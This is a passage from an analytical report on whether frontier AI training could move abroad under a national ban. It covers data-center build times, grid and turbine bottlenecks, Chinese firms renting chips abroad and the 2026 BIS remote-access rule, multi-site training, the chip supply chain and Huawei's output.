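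Most of this result follows from the discount rate. Receiving $10 billion one year later, at 6% a year, costs (in billions of dollars):

$$10 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.06}\right) \approx 0.57$$

That is within 5% of the model's answer. A company that discounts the future more heavily would lose more from the same delay. A frontier developer would also lose more, because its AI models would fall behind its competitors' while it waited. The paper mentions this effect, but the $543 million can't include it because revenue in the model is based on the hourly price of chips.

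The model applies to a company that is free to choose where to put a new data center. For that company, half a billion dollars is a good reason to prefer Texas to Frankfurt. The same amount would matter little if the United States banned training in Texas. Building in Germany takes 18 months longer than in the United States, and a delay of that length costs $877 million, or less than 9% of the site's value. No company would give up frontier training to avoid a loss of that size, so the slower timeline would delay a move abroad but hardly prevent it.

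A forced departure would also change these times, in both directions. The company would need at least ten times as much power as the model's site, and if its competitors had to leave too, they would all be competing for the same transformers, turbines and engineers. But the company would also choose the fastest way to get power, so the average would matter less.

The UAE looks like the obvious destination, since it comes out about 3.5% ahead of the United States in total value. That ranking ignores the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, which the Carnegie Endowment treats separately:

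| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction and other non-computing costs | Yearly insurance, as a share of capital cost | UAE compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% ahead |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% behind |
| Prolonged war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% behind |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls from first place to sixth. About half of its 11-percentage-point loss comes from insurance and construction costs, so time is no longer the only major factor in a war zone. The insurance assumption may also be too low. One estimate in the paper put war cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, five times the rate in the worse scenario, though an owner might insure only part of a site. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE by name. A developer choosing between Abu Dhabi and Finland would have to weigh Abu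 Dhabi's faster start against the chance of losing the building.

### Actual projects

The times for individual projects vary far more than the averages for countries:

| Project | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Tennessee | 122 days | Conversion of an existing factory |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 13 or about 16 months | Start of construction to first phase |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 18 months | Start of construction to nearly 500 MW |
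| Stargate UAE, first 1.4 GW | about 2.5 years (expected) | Start of construction to completion of the phase |
| Colt, Mumbai | about 3.5 or 6 years | Project timeline, or purchase of the land to first operation |
| Northumberland, England, 720 MW | 9 years (expected) | Full operation in 2036, with a first opening in 2030 |

Two rows have two figures because the Carnegie paper gives both. The three-month difference for Abilene matters little. The difference for Mumbai matters more, because the longer figure starts when Colt bought the land. If both figures describe the same site, about two and a half years passed between that purchase and the point where the country comparison starts counting. One Indian project isn't enough to establish how long early planning takes in general, but it shows that the stage the comparison leaves out can last as long as the whole American timeline.

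BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation, quotes xAI's account of building its Colossus cluster in four months after others had told it to expect 24. xAI saved time by moving into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, bringing in mobile gas generators and running turbines before it had formal air permits. A company could repeat this in another country if it found a large empty factory, a gas supply and a government willing to overlook missing permits, though perhaps no single location offers all three.

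GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), citing Epoch AI's survey, reports that sites built in the ordinary way take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Government programs can be slower. In June 2025, when Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission had just collected 76 expressions of interest in building large AI clusters. A year later, nobody had started construction on any of the proposed clusters.

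The largest gap in the evidence is how long construction would take in China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China's government can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital, and that the country generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. These facts suggest that China could build quickly, but they don't establish how long a training cluster would take, and the usual examples of fast Chinese construction are other kinds of buildings. Faster construction wouldn't help much anyway, because chips are scarcer than power in China.

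A replacement also has to keep up with the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a site planned at today's record size and opened two years from now will have about a tenth of the record by then:

$$2^{24/7} \approx 11$$

The record sites have all been American, so a strict US ban would slow frontier development overall as well as the company trying to catch up. The time it takes to replace a cluster abroad matters more if only one developer has to leave, or if another country imposes the ban.

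### Waiting for the grid

A gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. Data centers therefore wait in line for a connection. The Carnegie Endowment collected these waiting times, mostly from the International Energy Agency:

| Place | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
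| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Tokyo region (Kanto) | more than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia, Italy | under 3 years |
| United States overall | 1–3 years |

The British wait is much longer than the 34 months in the country comparison because that figure also includes sites that start on their own generators. Virginia's wait shows that a country's average can hide large regional differences. Someone planning a move would compare regions, since the wait is about three years in Scotland and often five or more in the rest of Britain.

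Part of the wait is physical. A large transformer takes more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, whereas it took one year before the pandemic. New transmission lines take years, and landowners can delay them further. But part of the wait is due to bad queueing. Developers file speculative requests in several places at once, and industry insiders say about two-thirds of data center requests disappear when developers have to pay a fee.

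A government determined to have a frontier laboratory could shorten the wait considerably, at least for one or two sites. Officials in the UAE can tell the state utilities to put AI projects first. Elsewhere, the government could let a data center connect early if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union would have room for about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these reduced their demand 1% of the time. This arrangement suits training better than serving users, because a training run can pause for an hour.

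### Generating power on site

The other way to avoid the queue is to generate power on site, usually with gas turbines or engines, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Colossus used about 460 megawatts of turbines before it got a grid connection, and Abilene relied on turbines for part of its first phase. The Texas environmental regulator approved Abilene's turbines in eleven days.

On-site power saves about a year in the United States, but the equipment is getting scarce. It typically takes one to two years to obtain, and analysts told the Carnegie Endowment that turbines of 50 megawatts or more now take two to three years or longer. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Fuel cells arrive in three or four months but cost considerably more.

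On-site generation also works better for a few hundred megawatts than for a gigawatt. Contractors have little experience with larger plants, and a site that depends on its own turbines needs spares in case some fail. Most operators see the generators as temporary, until the grid connection arrives.

If several developers left the United States at once, the turbine shortage would probably delay them more than any factor in the country comparison. Developers that own mobile generators might ease the shortage by taking them along, but only if the old site no longer needed the power.

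### What a company could ship

Chips, servers and networking equipment account for about 80% of a data center's capital cost according to Bank of America, and around 70% according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the cost of Stargate Abilene as $32 billion. If the same shares apply there, about $22–26 billion is equipment that could leave the country, and $6–10 billion is building, cooling and electrical work that would mostly have to stay.

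Transport is a minor problem. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so 500 racks come to about 700 tonnes, or seven flights if each plane carries 100 tonnes. Installing the racks takes longer. Epoch AI's figure of 150 days for fitting out a finished building is a reasonable guess, though xAI has shown that a determined company can go faster. An existing cluster could probably be running again within about six months if its owner had permission to export it and a building abroad with power and cooling ready.

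Moving the chips makes little sense until there is a building to house them. If they have a useful life of four years, two years in a warehouse would use up half of it, and newer chips would make the other half less valuable. If the ban covered only training, the owner would do better to keep using the old cluster at home to serve customers and order new chips for the foreign site. Although movable equipment makes up 70–80% of a cluster's cost, a company would probably move little of it.

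This may be why there is no well-documented case of anyone taking apart a large training cluster and rebuilding it in another country. The known cases are small and involve smuggling. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* mentions a report from late 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was training on thousands of Blackwell chips that had come out of data centers in Southeast Asia. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) describes a 72-chip system in Shanghai that its manufacturer traced to a customer in Malaysia. The last two articles may concern the same equipment.

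If the DeepSeek report is right, smugglers can move thousands of chips across a border. But that is at most a few percent of a frontier cluster, and a legal owner would not have smugglers' reasons for moving chips in small lots.

### Chinese companies that train abroad

Remote use has a much better test case in the Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this growth to an October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. Companies and their lawyers interpreted the rule as allowing rentals, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers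 of AI chips.

The largest deal known in detail is ByteDance's. According to The Decoder, it arranged with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in 500 systems that would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own the chips, and ByteDance would use them for research and for its customers outside China. One B200 has a little more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s. That is enough for serious training, but it would take eighteen such clusters to match Colossus 2.

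The plan was a big jump for Aolani. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that the company owned only about $100 million of hardware at the time and that it wasn't clear who was paying for the rest. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a smaller arrangement in Norway with Nscale, a British company. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, although Nscale's filing for a US share sale did not name ByteDance directly.

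ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.0 million H100-equivalents in remote use implies that Chinese companies got a bit more than a third of their computing power from abroad by the end of 2025. Reaching that share took roughly two years from the October 2023 rule and required new data centers. An industry expert in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) says that Chinese internet companies were building data centers in Southeast Asia over the two years to December 2026, both to serve local customers and to get around the ban. A good part of the apparent remote use was therefore new chips redirected to Malaysia, while the engineers stayed in China.

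### The rule that closed the route

The US license rule for this kind of renting took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the most computing a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license is equivalent to about 750 H100s. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be about 100 times that limit.

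The license requirement also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center operator who later starts to provide this kind of access must get a license, even if the chips arrived long before. The Vanguard USA adds that operators who already have such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future purchases. An exemption for the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use could matter to TikTok's owner, but it doesn't help with training language models.

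Whether renting was legal before November is now in dispute. BIS says its 2023 rule always forbade it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to the agency's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, and notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to restrict renting. The law firm has the better argument on the history, but that may do little to help a Malaysian operator who needs more chips from Nvidia next year.

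The effects were visible within two weeks. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and had notified partners such as Dell and Supermicro. The source is anonymous, so the claim deserves some caution. The article also reports that lenders had put off extending the loans of a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

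This history suggests that a developer facing a ban in the United States could keep working by using chips remotely. ByteDance was able to develop models for years on chips it did not own, outside its home country. But remote use is possible only as long as the government that controls the chips tolerates it. When that government changed its policy, the only alternative for China's companies was slower domestic chips.

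American developers would start from a better position under the current rules. The new rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for companies with US headquarters. An American developer could send chips to Malaysia without a license if it met the reporting requirements, unless Washington closed that route as part of the ban. It would probably lose the exclusion if it moved its headquarters abroad to escape a nationality rule. A separate requirement covers the UAE, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says it exempts only transactions among certain preapproved entities.

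The rule might free some capacity. Yicai's expert expects Southeast Asian operators to look for customers outside China, and a displaced American developer would be an excellent one. But even all of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad would not quite replace what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025, and they are spread over an unknown number of sites.

### Splitting one training run across several sites

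If no single foreign site is large enough, a developer could try to combine several. Whether this works depends on what data the sites have to exchange.

The easiest way is to give each site a complete copy of the model and a different part of the training data. After each step, the sites average the changes they want to make to the model, so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion numbers, at two bytes each, every site has to send about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a connection of one terabit per second, which is very fast for a link between countries, this takes:

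$$\frac{16 \text{ terabits}}{1 \text{ terabit per second}} = 16 \text{ seconds}$$

If the calculations for one step take 20 seconds, the chips could spend almost half of their time waiting. Distance adds little to the 16-second wait, because a signal crosses 10,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 0.05 seconds.

Distance matters a great deal if the sites split the work inside each layer of the model, because they have to exchange results at every layer before starting the next. In a model with 100 layers, one forward and one backward pass would take 200 exchanges, and the signal delay alone would add 10 seconds. Developers split layers this way between chips in the same rack, and there is no good reason to try it between Malaysia and Norway.

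The sites can also exchange their changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. If the sites in the example above waited 100 steps, they would communicate for 16 seconds per 2,000 seconds of calculation, and the time lost would fall below 1%. By 2025, DeepMind researchers had used a version of the method on models with billions of parameters and reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

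Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and the copies diverge while they train separately. Nobody outside the large developers knows how much quality a frontier model trained this way would lose. Each site must also be big enough to hold and train a full copy, so a collection of small clusters wouldn't work, but a few sites the size of ByteDance's could.

Other parts of the work are easier to spread across sites. In much of today's training, the model attempts problems and then learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is closer to serving a model to users than to ordinary training, so many separate sites can do it and send back only the results. Experiments on small models, which take up a large share of research computing, don't need one big cluster either. A developer with only mid-sized sites abroad could therefore continue most of its research, and would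 struggle mainly to train its next large model from scratch.

The BIS rule on remote access already covers this. According to National Law Review, the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so a Chinese company can't stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites and training on them together. A government could use the same clause to stop its own developers from splitting runs abroad, but to enforce it, the government would have to find the links between sites, which don't show up in satellite images.

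## Where AI chips are made and how supply could be redirected

A developer with a powered building abroad still needs chips. Taiwanese factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a new chip factory usually takes longer to build than a data center. Finished chips, however, can go to any buyer with a contract and, where the law requires one, an export license. Production is therefore slow to relocate, but finished chips could be redirected within months.

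### From the design to the server

Nvidia's B300, a chip of its Blackwell generation, depends on companies on three continents:

| Step | Leading firms | Main location | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Nikon and Canon in Japan, for older processes |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China |
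| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Amkor, ASE, Intel; JCET in China |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Dell, Supermicro |

Nvidia designs its AI chips but has no factories of its own. The scenarios in the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) imply that Nvidia would earn a little over 60% of American AI chip revenue in 2026. Google and Amazon also design chips, but mostly rent them out through their own cloud services.

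A lithography machine uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML is the only company that makes machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. Chinese chipmakers don't have them, and Epoch AI, in its September 2026 report on Huawei, expects no Chinese-made version until after 2030. Without EUV, a factory has to print each fine pattern in several passes, which is slow and expensive.

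TSMC earned about 70% of contract chipmakers' revenue in 2025, and its share of AI chips was higher. The process it uses for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 113 million for the best process that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, runs in volume.

Fabrication produces logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. To receive data quickly enough, they need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix had more than half of the HBM market in 2025. Micron is American but makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so each country's share of memory production also depends on whether it is counted by company nationality or factory location. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026.

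In packaging, TSMC joins a Blackwell chip's two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM by placing them side by side on a thin piece of silicon full of tiny wires, a technique it calls CoWoS. One bad connection at this stage can ruin the whole set of expensive parts. Epoch AI tracks logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS separately. Two chips can need very different amounts of each, so a count of finished chips can't be used to tell which one is limiting production, according to its *AI chip components documentation*.

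Server assembly is the easiest step to move, and the main firms already do it in several countries. It still takes some skill. Nvidia ran into manufacturing problems when it first put 72 Blackwell chips into one rack.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, but volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. The factory produced its first wafer of Blackwell chips almost a year later, in October 2025.

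This is probably close to a best case for building a factory in a new country. TSMC had already built many similar ones, the US government was paying part of the cost, and customers were waiting for the output.

TSMC's original plan for the site was 20,000 wafers a month. A standard wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimeters, which is roughly the size of Blackwell's. Suppose that 60% of the dies work, the low end of the Institute for Progress' estimate, and that each chip needs two. In a year the factory could then supply enough dies for:

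$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 12 \times 64 \times 0.6}{2} \approx 4.6 \text{ million chips}$$

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. In principle, a single, fairly modest factory making nothing else could have produced the logic dies for all of them.

But logic dies need memory and packaging to become working AI chips. At the end of 2025, wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and most of the memory came from South Korea. Amkor, an American packaging company, had just started building a plant nearby and planned to begin production in early 2028. TSMC's first Arizona factory also can't make Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which needs the newer 3-nanometer process. TSMC planned to start using that process at a second Arizona factory in 2027.

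CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* recommended in 2025 that the United States expand domestic chip fabrication and advanced packaging. It cited estimates that the supply of AI chips could grow by 30% to 100% a year. Reaching the top of that range would require every stage of production to expand without setbacks.

Memory is the stage most likely to hold up chip production in the next few years. In December 2025, Micron told investors that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. Epoch AI reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories through 2030, but a factory started today won't produce anything for years. Nvidia is already adapting its designs to the shortage. Its Rubin Ultra chip was initially reported to have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.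 In Epoch AI's model, Rubin Ultra makes up most of Nvidia's output in 2028, so Nvidia probably doesn't expect memory to be plentiful by then.

### Changing the buyer

Redirecting finished chips is much easier than relocating their production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to total 23 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, holds 1.475 million, or 6.4% of that output, which is a little over three weeks of production. Nvidia could supply the chips to replace Colossus 2 long before anyone abroad could finish a building to house them.

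Those three weeks of production are already committed to other customers, though, because buyers order well in advance. When factories run at full capacity, supplying a chip to one buyer means taking it from another's order. Making a new chip also takes longer than delivering a finished one. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production assumes five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip.

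A US ban on training would make the queue for chips less of a problem, because many of the displaced companies would already have chips on order. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. A company with chips on order for Texas could ask for delivery to Norway instead, without making other buyers wait longer. It would redirect only the chips it meant to use for training.

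Redirecting a small part of production can change countries' shares a great deal. The Institute for Progress calculated what would happen in 2026 if the United States sold China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of a B300. It measured output in B300-equivalents and expected American firms to produce 6.89 million and Chinese firms 0.167 million. If American customers get 75% of the American chips that do not go to China, a complete ban on exports to China gives them 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese customers:

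$$\frac{0.75 \times 6.89}{0.167} \approx 31$$

If 16% of the American output goes to China instead, the ratio falls to about 3.4:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.84 \times 6.89}{0.16 \times 6.89 + 0.167} \approx 3.4$$

For comparison, 16% is roughly what China would buy if it returned to its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls.

Chips that Nvidia designs for one market are harder to redirect. The H20 was a weakened chip for Chinese customers. When the US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Nvidia evidently did not expect other customers to pay the same price for a slower chip.

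### Who can block a shipment

The US government can block shipments that never enter the United States, because its foreign direct product rule applies US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to National Law Review, an AI chip covered by this rule remains covered even after it becomes part of a foreign server.

Before November 2026, exporters needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department had to remind exporters of the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies in May (Tolomia, 2026). The November rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad also added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to the list. Data centers in allied countries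 can still buy American chips, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule applies to factories as well. A chipmaker such as TSMC now generally needs a US license to supply advanced AI chips to a designer from China or any of the five added countries, unless US authorities have approved that designer. A Malaysian company therefore can't get around the rules by designing its own chip and ordering it from Taiwan. The United States cares about this route because of cases like Huawei, which Epoch AI reports bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024.

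A December 2024 rule also added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list of goods subject to US export controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

Under a rule from January 2026, the US government looks more favorably on license applications to export Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China, but only if it ships from the United States after a laboratory there has tested it. The government still presumes it will refuse applications to ship the H200 to China from another country, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer has to cross the Pacific twice. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the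 chip also incurs a 25% tariff on its way through the United States, as do covered chips for any other foreign customer.

The buyer's government can also stop a sale. In July 2025 the US government said it would allow H20 exports again, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that H200 shipments then stalled too. McGuire estimated in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. With official Nvidia sales on hold, Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

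Governments that host other parts of the supply chain can also restrict exports. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but Reuters reported in 2020 that the government had let the license lapse after US pressure, so ASML never shipped the machine. Japan has required export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since 2023, and Taiwan began requiring permission for exports to Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

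Controls have not stopped Chinese buyers from getting American chipmaking tools. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that Chinese buyers got these tools through Southeast Asia, while China's direct imports of such tools from the United States had fallen by more than 34%, to about $2 billion. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the main American toolmakers, each earned more than 30% of their 2025 sales in China, so stricter controls would cost them a lot.

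### What China makes for itself

Epoch AI starts its estimate of Huawei's output with memory, because that is what Huawei lacks most. It works out how many chips each source of memory could support, then multiplies by the performance of each chip. For 2026 this gives 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, which together equal 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's chip counts and performance ratings imply this breakdown:

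| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.6% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from stockpiles | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

About 43% of the computing power depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 export controls, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026.

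Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made HBM. That estimate leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM. Including the 950PR gives about 2.2% for 2026, so the 1% figure slightly understates what China can make alone. However, the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it to process users' prompts, and it would be a poor choice for training.

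The Carnegie Endowment gives a lower figure for China, 1–2% of American output in 2026. One of its sources, the Institute for Progress, collected forecasts of Huawei's production made in October 2025 or earlier, which ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. That is 0.9–2.3% of the 6.89 million the institute expected from all American firms. Carnegie applies this estimate to China as a whole, but it covers only Huawei. The research firm Bernstein estimated that other Chinese designers together produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. If that was still true in 2026, China's output would be 1.3–3.5% of America's.

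Carnegie's other source is McGuire, who multiplied the performance of each chip on Huawei's and Nvidia's published road maps by an assumed number of chips. If Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips falls to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. If it makes twice as many, the figure is 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two assumptions for that year.

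Most of the difference between "below 4%" and "1–2%" comes from the sources using different denominators. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. If Nvidia makes about 62% of American AI computing power, as the Institute for Progress' revenue figures suggest, all American firms together will produce about 37 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 would be 2.4% of that, just above the older 1–2% range.

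The rest of the gap reflects a change in the outlook for Huawei. In the lowest of the older forecasts, SemiAnalysis predicted that manufacturing bottlenecks would reduce Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI now expects the number of chips to almost double, and half of them are 950PRs, which avoid the worst bottleneck.

None of these estimates comes from a count of actual chips. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it wasn't certain that China had made any in volume without foreign parts. Epoch AI's total is close to the 1.5 million chips that The Wall Street Journal reported for 2026, but that figure is Huawei's own shipment forecast. Smuggled chips add to China's supply, but nobody can measure the amount well.

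### Could China catch up sooner?

These figures may well underestimate China. SemiAnalysis expects the memory maker CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China to no longer depend on foreign suppliers for advanced memory by 2028 and for AI chips in 2027 or 2028. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale on its own, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

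Huawei can also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, though the connections between distant chips are slower. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese developers have a strong reason to help improve it, since many of them can't get enough Nvidia chips.

The revenue figures that seem to support this case are inconsistent. Futurum puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, almost 14 times the figure nine quarters earlier. Four quarters at that level would total about $19 billion, but according to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects only $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Either Futurum's figure is too high or that quarter was exceptional.

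In an optimistic scenario for memory, Epoch AI assumed that China would make 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some existing forecasts, and would use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a large increase but still only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

More memory doesn't make Huawei's chips any faster. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it estimates, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. Together, these estimates give Nvidia about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

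Huawei can't easily catch up by making larger chips, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies without one is:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Here $D$ is the number of defects per square millimeter and $A$ is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, which would raise the share that work from 18% to 35% in this example, although smaller dies also do less computing.

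In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other. China is good at packaging, and most of the tools for joining the layers are not under export controls. But Huawei's first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship one on a much denser process in 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips have unreliable, poorly documented software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

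The reply is convincing about whether Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030, but less so as a reason to ignore China if there were an American ban. Huawei's total output in 2026 would fill only 60% of Colossus 2, but 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would fill eight clusters that size. If American companies stopped building larger training clusters, Chinese developers could take the lead even if Huawei still produced less than Nvidia.

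### Which countries could cut off the others

Only the United States could both stop a large part of the world's frontier training at home and deny most other countries the chips to replace it. Its companies design the chips, and its export rules already reach factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea. To keep developers from avoiding a training ban by moving abroad, it would have to extend license requirements to the allied countries that can now buy freely. It could not easily stop anyone from training on chips they already have, and it has little control over the chips that China makes without foreign parts.

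Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of AI chips within months, and South Korea could do nearly the same by withholding memory. Neither hosts much frontier training, so banning it there would achieve little. They could instead make their exports conditional on what buyers do with the chips. This would be drastic for either country, since it would risk its most important industry and its relations with the United States.

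The Netherlands and Japan could slow the construction of new chip factories by withholding new machines, but existing factories would keep producing for some time without them. Refusing to service machines already in use would affect production sooner.

China could ban training at home, but it couldn't cut off the supply of AI chips to others, because so few of them come from China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supply as the United States. China's leverage comes from raw materials. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his government had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments. China could use the same threat to get chips or to make an American embargo more damaging to the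 United States.

Countries such as Malaysia, the UAE, France and the United Kingdom host data centers but control no essential step in making AI chips. If one of them banned frontier training, Nvidia could send the next delivery to a neighboring country, and the government that imposed the ban could not stop it.

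## Where leading AI researchers work and how fast they could leave

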